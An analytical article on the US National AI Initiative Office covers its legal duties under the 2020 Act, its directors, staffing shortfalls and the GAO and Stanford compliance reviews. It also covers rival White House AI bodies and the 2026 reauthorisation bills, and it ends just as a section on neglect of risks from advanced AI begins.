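# Assessments and criticisms of the National AI Initiative Office

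## What the Office is and what the law requires of it

The National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO, or the Office) is a small coordinating office within the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science and technology and coordinates research programmes across federal agencies. OSTP set up the Office in January 2021 because Congress had required it to in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act), which became law on January 1, 2021 as one division of a much longer defence bill. The Office's job is to support the National AI Initiative (the Initiative), a ten-year federal programme of AI research, education, standards work and coordination between agencies, which the Act also provided for.

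The Initiative's forerunner was the "American AI Initiative", which President Trump launched by executive order in February 2019 to promote investment in AI research and improve its coordination. According to FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House*, Congress wrote that policy into statute with the 2020 Act. Only Congress can repeal the law behind the Office, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's main order on AI.

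The Office is one of ten executive-branch groups that help oversee or advise on federal AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of federal AI duties by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO traces four of the ten, including the Office, to an act of Congress.

When the Office launched, Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, called it a "central hub for national AI research and policy", and FedScoop expected it to implement a national AI strategy. The duties Congress set out in law are much narrower, and they are a fairer standard for judging the Office than these early expectations.

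### Who has directed it

The OSTP director appoints the Office's director. Lynne Parker, the Office's first director, was also deputy US chief technology officer. She stayed on under President Biden and announced her resignation in August 2022, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

The record after that is less complete. In early 2023, Mark Latonero moved from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to a new post as the Office's deputy director, MeriTalk reported. The next director on record is Wade Shen, though it is unclear exactly when Shen took over. Axios (2023) described Shen as a deputy chief technology officer in August of that year, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *OSTP Staff as of October 2, 2023* (2023) lists Shen as director of the Office, with Latonero still the deputy.

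Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor, had joined OSTP earlier in 2023. FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy* described her job as including a role as a principal adviser to the Office. An archived Biden White House page lists her as the Office's director, as does the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Deirdre K. Mulligan*. Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador, held the post until January 2025, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. The Milken Institute's *Karen Kornbluh* also lists the job, though both biographies shorten the Office's name. The most likely order is Shen, Mulligan, then Kornbluh, but none of these sources dates the handovers.

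There appears to be no public record of a director since Kornbluh left. Parker returned to OSTP in January 2025, but to jobs other than the directorship of the Office. Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) had reported that she would run the President's council of science advisers and act as counselor to the OSTP director. MeriTalk reported that she was OSTP's principal deputy director by the time she retired later in 2025. In September 2025 GAO still described the Office as having a director and borrowed staff, but it named nobody and its wording closely follows the statute's, so the description is weak evidence that anyone held the post.

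All four documented directors held another OSTP title at the same time. Parker was a deputy chief technology officer, Shen was a senior adviser to OSTP's director, and Mulligan and Kornbluh each served as principal deputy chief technology officer.

### The four duties

In the 2020 Act, now codified in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, Congress gave the Office's director four duties.

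The first is to give "technical and administrative support" to two committees. One, the Interagency Committee, is made up of agency representatives and coordinates federal work under the Initiative. The Select Committee on AI, which the White House had created in 2018, fills this role. OSTP's director co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, in yearly rotation. The other, the National AI Advisory Committee (the advisory committee), is a panel of outside experts whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints to advise the President and the Office. This is secretariat work, so although the Office may well draft much of what the committees issue, the committees make the decisions in it.

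Second, the Office must act as the point of contact on federal AI activities for other federal agencies, companies, universities, nonprofits, professional societies, state governments and anyone else it thinks fit. The purpose is "to exchange technical and programmatic information", so people who need to know which agency is doing what should be able to ask the Office.

The third duty is "regular public outreach to diverse stakeholders", and Congress specifically named civil rights and disability rights organisations. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress said the outreach is needed so that the Initiative can take public input into account. But it did not define "regular" or require the Office to publish the input it receives or respond to it.

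The fourth duty is to promote federal agencies' access, not the general public's, to the technologies, best practices and expertise that come out of the Initiative. If a university institute with Initiative funding found a better way to check medical scans, for example, the Office would have to bring the method to the attention of an agency such as the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Office would have no duty to build the system, buy it or make the department use it.

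Congress set no deadline or target for any of the four, and GAO lists them with "no due date." An outsider can therefore check whether the Office did these things, but has to judge whether it did enough.

### Staff and money

The law says the Office "shall have sufficient staff to carry out such responsibilities", which is the closest Congress came to setting a standard for its resources. The law sets no headcount and no test of sufficiency other than the Office's four duties. The same sentence allows for detailees, employees lent by other agencies, such as Latonero, who was on loan from NIST.

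The section that creates the Office does not authorise any sum for it, though Congress authorised specific sums elsewhere in the Act. By the figures in the U.S. Code, the authorisations for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 add up to about $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation and about $1.15 billion for the Energy Department, and the Act authorises $10 million for an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. An authorisation only permits funding, and the money itself comes through separate spending laws, so the lack of an authorisation does not forbid OSTP to fund the Office out of its own budget. But it leaves critics with no figure in the Act to show how large Congress thought the Office should be.

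Instead of specifying a sum for the Office, Congress asked for a yearly estimate of what it needs. OSTP's director must work out the figure with the participating agencies and send it to Congress with "an agreed summary of contributions from each agency". Congress evidently meant the agencies to share the cost. The clause calls the Office the "Initiative Coordination Office", a name missing from the Act's definitions, which looks like a drafting slip. Because OSTP's director is responsible for the estimate, a missing one would be a failing of OSTP, the Office's parent.

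### Who owes what

The table sets out the main duties under the 2020 Act, because it is easy to mistake other bodies' work for the Office's. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and issues binding guidance to them.

| Who | What they owe | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Office, through its director | Support for both committees; a point of contact; public outreach; promoting agencies' access to the Initiative's results | No deadlines |
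| OSTP director | Setting up the Office and appointing its director; setting up and co-chairing the Interagency Committee; an estimate of the Office's funding needs | Estimate every year, with the President's budget request |
| Interagency Committee | A strategic plan with goals and metrics; a coordinated budget proposal to OMB; a report to Congress on spending | Plan by January 1, 2023, then updates at least every three years; budget proposal every year; report every year, within 90 days of the budget request |
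| Advisory committee | Advice to the President and the Office; a report to the President and Congress | First report by January 1, 2022, then at least every three years |
| NIST | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks; support for technical standards; consultation with outside experts | Framework by January 1, 2023, then periodic updates |

The Interagency Committee is responsible for the strategic plan and the spending report, the documents outsiders are most likely to look for. If either is late or thin, the Office's share of the blame depends on how well it supported the committee, which is much harder to see from outside.

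Congress also gave the advisory committee the job of reviewing the Initiative. The committee's thirteen topics include the Initiative's progress, its management, the balance of its funding and whether it deals adequately with safety and ethics. The committee is supposed to measure progress against the metrics in the Interagency Committee's plan, so its review can only be as good as those metrics. The metrics are for the agencies that carry out the Initiative, and Congress did not ask for any on the Office's own work. The committee also relies on the Office for support, even though the Office is part of what it reviews.

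Besides GAO, Congress has the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes nonpartisan background reports for members and their staff. CRS explains policy and lays out options, but it does not conduct audits.

### What the Office cannot do

The section of the statute on the Office requires its director to provide support, serve as a contact, conduct outreach and promote access. Nothing in that section lets the Office give orders to agencies, veto projects or compel anyone to hand over information.

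The Office has no control over budgets either. The Interagency Committee proposes a coordinated budget for the Initiative to OMB, OMB reviews it, and Congress decides what to fund. The Office helps the committee prepare its proposal.

The Office's duties involve companies only as some of the parties with which it exchanges information. It cannot license or inspect AI systems or fine developers. NIST's risk framework is the closest thing in the Act to a set of rules for industry, but it is voluntary, and Congress said it must not require the use of particular products.

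Congress told the President to carry out the Initiative "acting through the Initiative Office, the Interagency Committee, and agency heads". A president could perhaps use that passage to give the Office some real power, but the activities that follow do not include regulation. They are research support, education and training, planning between agencies, outreach, making use of existing investments, a network of research institutes and cooperation with allies. A president could certainly make agencies listen to the Office, but its influence would then depend on the President's own authority and could end with the next administration.

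Congress explicitly barred anyone associated with the Initiative from using the Act to approve, direct or interfere with an intelligence activity, or to change how intelligence information is classified. The Act has no matching clause for ordinary civilian agencies, but the Office still lacks power over them because Congress gave it none.

GAO counted 94 AI requirements in force as of July 2025 that applied across the government or affected all of it. Fifteen of them fell to OMB and nine to OSTP. Only one of OSTP's nine names the Office's director as the responsible party, and it contains the four duties. So if a department neglects its AI paperwork or OMB is slow with guidance, the finding is about that department or OMB. The 2020 Act gave the Office no means of forcing either of them to act.

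### The end date

The Initiative ends on January 1, 2031, ten years after the 2020 Act became law. The sunset clause does not mention the Office, but Congress defined the Office's responsibilities "with respect to the Initiative", so its statutory work would end on the same date, even if OSTP kept the Office in name.

Congress could extend the programme before then, and some members have begun preparing to do so. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a subcommittee hearing on January 14, 2026, says one purpose of the hearing was to inform legislation that would reauthorise the 2020 Act. The only witness listed was Kratsios, who had helped launch the Office five years earlier and, as director of OSTP by then, had the power to appoint its next head.

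## What audits and compliance studies found

No outside reviewer appears to have assessed how well the Office carries out its four duties. GAO has reviewed federal AI work several times since the Office opened, and Stanford University researchers have twice counted the federal AI rules that agencies followed, but both mostly checked duties assigned to other bodies. Only one finding, against OSTP, concerns work close to the Office's own.

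### The catalogue of duties

GAO's September 2025 catalogue of 94 requirements and ten oversight groups is the review that deals most directly with the Office. The auditors read five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda, and kept the requirements that were current and affected the whole government. For the ten groups, they also used charters, agency documents and websites. Their stated aims were to describe the requirements and the groups' roles, so they did not test whether the Office or anyone else was doing its job.

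A duty's inclusion in GAO's catalogue doesn't show that anyone is carrying it out. For example, the catalogue lists the Select Committee's duty to give technical expertise to the National Council for the American Worker. OSTP had told GAO that this council no longer exists, but GAO kept the entry because the executive order behind it is still in effect. The catalogue would likewise list the Office's duties even if the Office had no staff.

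The auditors also had limited access, as OSTP and OMB both declined to meet them. OSTP sent written feedback on the findings and technical comments on the draft, while OMB did not respond to the request for comments. Written feedback is probably good enough for a catalogue of legal duties, but a meeting would have let the auditors ask how many people the Office had and what they did.

CRS's background reports on AI from 2021, 2023 and 2025 do not evaluate the Office either. To do so, CRS would have to choose a standard, collect evidence of what the Office did and compare the two. A CRS report's statement that the 2020 Act created an office to support federal AI work is good evidence of what the law requires, but it does not show how well the Office meets those requirements.

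### GAO's test of compliance

GAO's December 2023 review tested agencies' performance but not the Office's. Between April 2022 and December 2023, auditors compared agencies' plans and documents with 18 requirements and rated each requirement as fully, partly or not implemented. Six requirements applied to agencies with government-wide roles, such as OMB, and 12 applied to individual agencies. The review covered 23 large civilian agencies and left out the Defense Department, which GAO had recently audited separately.

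The 18 requirements came from the AI in Government Act of 2020, two executive orders from 2019 and 2020, and an OMB memorandum on regulating AI. None came from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created the Office. The two acts are easy to confuse because Congress passed them within days of each other, but the AI in Government Act is mainly about how agencies use AI themselves.

Across the wider government, ten of the 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them individually, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information for every use. OMB had not issued the guidance on buying and using AI that was due in September 2021. The Commerce Department and the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies buy technology, had carried out all the government-wide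 duties the auditors checked.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, OMB, the Transportation Department and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring rules, had together implemented four of them, according to GAO's later catalogue. That count slightly overstates progress, because one of the four called for OMB to publish a roadmap of its planned AI guidance, and GAO closed it on the basis of a roadmap in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump has since cancelled that order.

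Four out of 35 after 19 months is a poor start, though agencies often take years to act on GAO's advice. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to OSTP's director, reported that agencies across the government had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations made five years earlier, while OSTP had implemented 67 percent. OSTP's rate covers all of its work, from manufacturing to research security, so it does not measure the Office's record or even OSTP's record on AI policy.

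### The recommendation to OSTP

One of the 35 recommendations went to OSTP. Trump's 2019 order required the Select Committee to decide which agencies were "implementing agencies", which had duties to promote American AI. Implementing agencies with the power to regulate AI also had to send OMB a plan for following its memorandum on regulation. OSTP told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 agencies, and that agencies with a member on the Select Committee should have known they were included. GAO found that OSTP had not told the agencies about their designation, and some of them said they were unaware of it.

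GAO recommended that OSTP's director send agencies a list of those designated to implement the 2019 order. According to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*, OSTP disagreed, saying that the order required it and the Select Committee to designate agencies but did not require anyone to announce the designations. GAO replied that, without an announcement, some agencies were uncertain what they had to do. OSTP may well be right about the order's wording, but GAO's practical argument is stronger, because an agency that doesn't know it has been designated is unlikely to write the plan.

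This is the closest an audit has come to examining the Office. The Office supports the Select Committee and serves as a contact for agencies, so notifying 14 of them of their status is the kind of job one would expect it to do.

Still, the finding is against OSTP, the Office's parent. GAO addressed the recommendation to OSTP's director and did not determine who within OSTP should have passed the list on. The Select Committee's duty to designate agencies dates from 2019, almost two years before the Office opened, so the problem may predate the Office. The Office had more than two years to fix it before GAO reported, but would have needed the agreement of OSTP's leaders, who thought no announcement was necessary.

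GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024) made the recommendation one of eight priorities for OSTP and argued that the lack of a list had contributed to agencies' failure to adopt basic practices for managing AI. Ten months later, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) removed the priority label but said OSTP should still act. By July 2025, only three agencies had implemented any of the 35 recommendations, and OSTP was not one of them.

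The current status of the recommendation from GAO's 2023 review is unclear. GAO's page for the review marks it as open, but the note beside it dates from July 2024. In a June 2026 letter, GAO counted ten open recommendations to OSTP but identified only the four with priority status, none of which concerns AI.

### Why the compliance rates differ so much

Other reviews of federal AI rules have produced figures from 27 to 100 percent. The figures differ mostly because the reviewers chose different rules and looked for evidence in different ways.

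The lowest figure comes from a Stanford paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (December 2022). Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public documents showing that the government had met 45 requirements from the AI in Government Act and the 2019 and 2020 executive orders. GAO used the same law and orders a year later, so the two reviews partly measure the same failures and shouldn't count as independent evidence about federal AI policy.

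The Stanford tables show nine, two and one requirements met, a total of 12 of 45 (27 percent), although the body text gives 11. Seven were unmet. The researchers could not determine the status of the remaining 26, more than half of the total.

The true compliance rate depends heavily on the 26 requirements whose status was unclear. If agencies had met all of them without publishing the evidence, the rate would be 38 of 45, or 84 percent. If they had met none of them, it would be 27 percent. Agencies had met 63 percent of the 19 requirements whose status was clear, but there is no reason to assume the same rate for the rest. The study is strong evidence that outsiders could not verify compliance, but much weaker evidence of how many requirements agencies met.

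The study did not test the Office's duties, because none of the three instruments it examined was the 2020 Act. The researchers still called for stronger leadership from the Office. That may be good advice, since someone had to track all these requirements and the Office was already supposed to support coordination between agencies. But the recommendation is about who could help solve the problem, and the number of unmet requirements doesn't show that the Office caused it.

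GAO reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it selected from Biden's 2023 AI order. OSTP and OMB shared one of them, which was to identify where the government most needed more AI talent, which kinds of talent to recruit first and how to speed up hiring. The result counts in favour of OSTP but is only weak evidence about the Office, since the task came from the President's order.

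The perfect score also covers only 13 of the order's requirements. GAO later noted that the order contained more than 100, so the auditors had checked at most about an eighth of them. They chose the 13 rather than drawing them at random, so the score doesn't show that agencies did equally well on the rest.

A second Stanford study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (January 2025), found that 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans expected of them under the 2019 order, compared with 30 of 35 under a memorandum that OMB issued in March 2024. This is an apparent improvement from about 13 percent to 86 percent.

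But the plans covered different subjects. Under the 2019 order and OMB's memorandum on regulation, an agency had to identify its legal powers over other people's AI and describe any regulation it was considering. The 2024 memorandum covered how agencies govern their own use of AI. An agency might find one plan much easier to write than the other, or have little to say about regulation.

The sets of agencies also differed, and the first set is hard to determine. OSTP had not distributed its list of implementing agencies, so some agencies did not know they were on it, and outside researchers had no official list to count against. The figure of 5 in 40 could therefore reflect agencies that ignored the requirement, agencies that did not know about it, and perhaps some that were not subject to it.

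The improvement is probably real in one respect, because by early 2025 the public could read far more agency AI plans than before. The most obvious explanation is OMB's new memorandum, since OMB can issue binding guidance and the Office cannot. Neither Stanford figure is a before-and-after measure of the Office's influence.

### The plans and reports that the Act requires

Another way to judge the 2020 Act is to check whether the documents it calls for appeared on time. GAO lists their due dates but not whether they were met, though some of the dates can be compared with other public records.

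According to the timeline in GAO's 2023 review, NIST published its framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, the month it was due. The advisory committee's first report was due on January 1, 2022, but the committee did not exist until April of that year, and it published its first-year report in May 2023, some 16 months late. The delay began with the Secretary of Commerce, who appoints the members, and the Office could not have supported the committee before they were appointed.

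The Select Committee released its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* in May 2023, more than four months after the January 1 deadline. The Office's support for the committee could have affected the timing, as could the agencies that had to agree on the text or the White House officials who had to clear it.

The clearest public evidence of the Office's own work is a budget document dated November 28, 2022, which GAO cites as a supplement to the President's budget for fiscal year 2023. Its title names both the Office and an older programme that coordinates computing research. According to the document, agencies requested $1.8 billion for non-defence AI research and development.

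This supplement may have been meant as the yearly spending report that the Act requires from the Interagency Committee. If so, it was about five months late, because the report is due within 90 days of the President's budget request, which Biden sent to Congress in late March. It is also unclear whether the supplement contains everything the law requires. The report must break down spending by department, including Defense, and describe any AI research institutes the departments have set up, so the $1.8 billion total would not be enough by itself.

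The most useful document for judging the Office would be OSTP's yearly estimate of the money the Office needs. GAO lists the estimate as a current requirement but does not record whether OSTP has ever sent one to Congress. With several years of estimates, critics could compare the Office's resources with what OSTP, its parent, considered adequate.

### What an audit of an AI office looks like

GAO has continued to publish work on AI in 2026, but on other subjects. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that the agencies it spoke with did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI. Sharing those lessons falls outside the Office's duty to promote agencies' access to best practices, which covers only what comes out of the Initiative. OMB had asked the General Services Administration to build a shared collection of purchasing advice. In May, GAO published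 a framework for comparing American AI capabilities with those of other countries.

An October 2026 GAO review of the Pentagon is a better guide to what is missing. A Senate committee report had called for GAO to examine how the Defense Department was carrying out and overseeing its rules on responsible AI. GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing in the work of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads on AI across the department. It recommended that the officer define roles in the forum for resolving disputes over responsible AI, decide how often the forum meets, and address the staff shortage.

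The review also found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Auditors would find it harder to produce such a figure for the Office, which has no authorised headcount. They could still count its staff and detailees, ask agencies whether they had ever contacted it, check how often it met civil rights and disability rights groups, and find out whether committee members got their papers on time. GAO could start such a review without a request from Congress, since it did both its 2023 and 2025 reviews under its own legal authority.

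## Staffing, leadership and authority

The best public count of the Office's staff comes from its own advisers, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. According to the committee's *NAIAC Year 1 Report* (2023), for most of its existence the Office had the equivalent of three full-time employees, all of them detailees, and "nine advisors in total". This most likely means that nine people on loan from other agencies each gave the Office about a third of their time. The director's post had been vacant since Lynne Parker left in August 2022.

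The advisory committee warned President Biden that the Office could not keep meeting its legal duties without adequate staff and leadership. It asked for a director immediately and for at least six permanent, full-time employees. It also asked Biden to appoint a US chief technology officer, a post that had been empty throughout the administration.

### Staff on loan

The 2020 Act allows the Office to use detailees, who are employees on loan from other agencies. A detailee from the National Science Foundation knows whom to call there, and the home agency often keeps paying the salary, which suits an office with no budget line. But when a detailee goes home, the Office loses that person's contacts and memory of what the agencies agreed. A detailee who spends a third of the week at the Office also has another boss to satisfy on the other days. Detailees can also have a conflict of interest,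 because the Office helps the Interagency Committee prepare a joint budget proposal, and an employee of one science agency may help weigh that agency's plans against a rival's.

Six posts would be a small staff for the job. Besides helping with the Interagency Committee's yearly paperwork, the Office had to support an advisory committee that had 26 members and five working groups in its first year. If the staff did nothing except keep in touch with the Defense Department and the 23 civilian agencies in GAO's 2023 review, six employees would have four agencies each, and three full-time equivalents would have eight each. That would leave no time for public outreach or for either committee.

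NIST did some of the work of supporting the advisory committee. The committee thanked NIST for administering it, and thanked Mark Latonero, by then the Office's deputy director, in a long list of individual helpers. The Office may have had too few staff to provide the support itself. It is equally possible that the Commerce Department, which appoints the committee's members and contains NIST, preferred to run the committee itself.

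OSTP would find it hard to spare six permanent posts. It had 24 full-time equivalents in fiscal year 2025 and an estimated 33 in 2026, counting only staff funded from its own appropriation, according to the House Science Committee's hearing charter *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Six posts would be a quarter of the 2025 total and 18 percent of the 2026 estimate. OSTP's budget is flat at about $8 million a year and Congress doesn't usually divide it by subject, so without new money OSTP would have to take people from other fields, such as quantum computing or research security. These figures are a few years later than the advisory committee's request, so they give only a rough sense of scale, but they suggest that OSTP borrows so many staff because it has very few posts of its own.

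The advisory committee's headcount for the Office is credible, because the committee saw the Office from close by and officials could easily have corrected a wrong number. Its opinion that the Office needed strengthening deserves more caution, because the committee relies on the Office for support and would gain from a larger one. One committee member, Daniel Ho, co-wrote the 2022 Stanford study, which had already called for stronger leadership from the Office. The committee cited that study as evidence that agencies need senior AI leaders. It also thanked Ho's two co-authors for their help and listed Parker, the Office's first director, among the experts who had shared their insights. The agreement between Stanford, the committee and Parker is therefore partly agreement among a few people who already knew one another's views. However, the committee's 26 members came from companies, universities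 and civil society, and they presented their recommendations as a consensus.

### The empty director's post

When the advisory committee reported in May 2023, the Office had been without a director for nine months. Wade Shen held the title by October 2, 2023, so the vacancy lasted at most about fourteen months.

Senator Maggie Hassan raised the director vacancy at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Parker replied that having a director was imperative for dealing with the challenges of AI, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023). Parker also argued that leadership gaps make it hard for agencies to develop and control the technology, according to Federal Times' *Ideas for AI in government are there. The people aren't, experts say* (2023). But those gaps included agencies with no chief AI officer and some 40,000 unfilled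 cybersecurity jobs. Her argument was about the whole government, so it doesn't show how much harm the director vacancy alone caused.

*Testimony of Lynne E. Parker* (Parker, 2023) contains ten written recommendations to the senators. Filling her old job was not among them, probably because the hearing was about agencies' own use of AI.

Work continued during the vacancy, including the budget supplement of November 2022. The Select Committee's research strategy came out late, but the vacancy is only one possible reason.

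The Office probably lost standing. A deputy on loan from NIST can circulate drafts and collect comments, but is badly placed to press a cabinet department for an overdue text or to argue for the Office among senior White House staff. The timing was also bad, because OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after Parker left, and the White House worked out much of its response while the Office had no director.

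The advisory committee renewed its request in January 2025, in a draft for the incoming Trump administration, *NAIAC Insights for the Administration of President Donald J. Trump*. The draft called for a "fully staffed and resourced" Office with a director who would report to a chief technology officer, but this time gave no number. The members voted for the draft, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*.

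This second request is weaker evidence of a shortage than the first. Karen Kornbluh had been director until that month, and every new administration has senior posts to fill, so the members may just have been asking Trump to keep the Office going. They also presented the Office as Trump's achievement, the product of a law he signed in 2019, but the 2020 Act became law in January 2021, when Congress overrode his veto of the defence bill that contained it.

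### The case for a stronger coordinator

More staff would not give the Office more power. Parker told the senators that Congress had created two bodies to coordinate work on AI, the Office and a centre of expertise at the General Services Administration, but had given neither the job of leading agencies in their practical use of the technology. She proposed a council of chief AI officers, one from each agency, which OMB and the Office would lead together. OMB would bring its oversight of agencies' performance, purchasing and information technology, and the Office would bring technical knowledge and contacts inside and outside government. This is the most practical of the proposals because it pairs the Office with a body that can already issue binding guidance.

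The advisory committee went further and wanted the President to create a Chief Responsible AI Officer, in either OMB or the Office, to put the government's principles for trustworthy AI into practice across agencies. The choice between the two matters a great deal, because in OMB the officer would work beside the people who write binding guidance and review budgets, while in the Office the officer would have only the authority that the President's order conferred. The committee may have overestimated the Office's existing powers, since it asked for money to support the Office's "oversight responsibilities", and Congress never gave the Office oversight of other agencies.

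The advisory committee also proposed an Emerging Technology Council of cabinet secretaries and senior White House staff, perhaps chaired by the vice president. It would handle questions that cut across civil rights, the economy and national security. The committee left open whether the council should be a temporary measure until OSTP and the Office were stronger or a permanent partner for them.

The National Security Commission on AI, a temporary panel that Congress created in 2018, proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president in its final report of March 2021. It argued that technology policy divides powerful departments and that only someone of very high rank can settle their disputes. The commission could hardly have been judging the Office's performance, because the Office was only two months old. The advisory committee cited the commission's report as a precedent,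 along with two failed attempts at legislation and a 2022 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which grew out of the commission and has the same chairman, Eric Schmidt.

The National Taxpayers Union's *AI Action Plan* (2026) called coordination through OSTP "inherently fragile" because OSTP has no regulatory authority of its own and little money, and its priorities can change with its leaders. The group, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, proposes reauthorising the 2020 Act to give coordination a firmer legal basis. The criticism applies even more strongly to the Office, which is a small part of OSTP.

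A good reply to these criticisms is that the White House can coordinate AI policy without enlarging the Office. OMB can already bind agencies, as it did with its 2024 memorandum, and a council of cabinet secretaries can settle a dispute because its members run the departments concerned. A larger Office could do neither. Even the advisory committee conceded that OSTP and other White House offices "successfully coordinate AI" and that an existing office could take on the extra work.

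This reply is weakened by the fact that councils created by a president's order lack the Office's legal permanence. But the vacancy shows that permanence is worth little by itself, since the 2020 Act kept the Office in existence for those months without filling the director's post. The best case for the Office is administrative. Somebody has to track what each agency is doing, collect late contributions and get papers to committees, and cabinet secretaries won't do it. Six permanent employees would help with that work far more than new legal powers would.

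### Where authority has gone

Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a White House AI Council of cabinet secretaries and heads of White House offices, under the deputy chief of staff for policy. OSTP's director had a seat, but the Office did not. The order also provided for a council on agencies' use of AI, with OMB's director as chair and OSTP's director as vice chair. Parker had suggested a similar council, but with the Office as co-leader. The White House AI Council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

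In 2025 the lead passed to OSTP itself. It led the writing of America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released that July after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, and it oversees the plan's implementation, according to the House Science Committee. The Office's staff may have contributed, since gathering public input and coordinating agencies are close to its legal duties, but the committee credited OSTP. The committee also described coordinating the Initiative, the reason the Office exists, as a task that Congress had given OSTP. Parker, the Office's first director, helped run federal AI policy in 2025 from a more senior job as OSTP's principal deputy director. She left after the plan came out, as reported in FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*.

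The Office has a clearer potential role in the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to build a shared AI platform for science. An Energy Department under secretary directs the project, and OSTP coordinates the participating agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, which includes the Select Committee on AI that the Office supports. Any role for the Office would again be as a secretariat.

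The Commerce Department has taken on work that overlaps with the Office's. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main government contact for AI testing and research. The two roles differ, because the Office's duty is to be a point of contact for federal AI activities in general, but a company with a new model to test would now call the centre. For fiscal year 2027 Trump requested $27 million for the centre. The requested increase would support 34 new posts for AI work at NIST, one more than the House Science Committee's figure for the whole of OSTP.

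By June 2026, the people competing to lead on AI far outranked any director of the Office. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. Among the main architects of Trump's AI policy, David Sacks had stepped back and Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Lutnick had just imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic, and Bessent was at odds with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, over the government's response to AI.

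Axios mentioned neither OSTP nor the Office, but this is poor evidence about the Office's performance, because reporters covering power in the White House would probably leave out a secretariat even if it were working well. The quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross is better evidence about the Office's authority. Advocates of a stronger coordinator want someone who can settle such disputes, which the Office has no power to do.

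The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2026 Trump announced another group, an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. It is unclear whether the Office has any part in it.

### What reauthorisation would change

The House Science Committee has begun to amend the 2020 Act, but the changes so far would strengthen other bodies. On June 25, 2026, it voted unanimously for a bill to put the Commerce Department's AI centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The table compares the Office's position under the Act with the centre's terms in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

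| | The Office, under the 2020 Act | The centre, under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | No authorised sum | $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| Staff | "Sufficient staff", including detailees | Staff as the Secretary of Commerce finds necessary, with special hiring and pay rules for up to 15 experts |
| Place in White House policy | Supports two committees | Director joins any AI policy process that the President's executive office convenes |
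| Yearly report to Congress | OSTP's estimate of the Office's funding needs | Budget, goals, metrics and staffing gaps |
| Power to regulate | None | None |

The centre's director could also send recommendations directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. This would give a Commerce Department official a legal right to take part in White House discussions of AI policy that the Office's director lacks, even though the Office is inside the White House. The Office also has no equivalent of the centre's reporting rule. Because Congress did not ask for a yearly account of the Office's staffing gaps, the evidence for them is one sentence from an advisory committee.

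Even the centre's resources are unsettled. The House Science Committee put off possible changes to the centre's funding, and members withdrew two amendments, one on funding and one to let the centre hire enough technical experts, according to the committee's record of the session.

The same day, the House committee voted 29 to 0 for a second bill, which would create a permanent national resource to give researchers computing power and data for AI. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would put the National Science Foundation in charge of the resource and require the Interagency Committee to support, coordinate and assess it along with other research programmes. Because the Office supports the Interagency Committee, the bill would probably add to the Office's work, but it provides no staff or money for the Office. LegiScan's *US HB2385*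 (2025) lists the vote as the latest action on the bill.

The broader *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), still a discussion draft from a Republican and a Democrat in the House, would also add the Commerce centre to the 2020 Act. One section covers coordination between agencies and facilities for testing AI, but no section heading mentions the Office.

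Neither of the two bills the House committee approved would change the Office's four duties or the Initiative's end date. If Congress passed both and did nothing else, the Office would reach 2031 with no authorised budget or minimum staff.

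## Whether the focus on competitiveness neglected risks from advanced AI

Adding staff would not satisfy critics who object to the Office's purpose. They would argue that the Office paid little attention to the dangers of advanced AI because Congress made US leadership in AI research the Initiative's first stated purpose, and an office with few staff concentrates on its stated purposes. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that researchers expect to follow.

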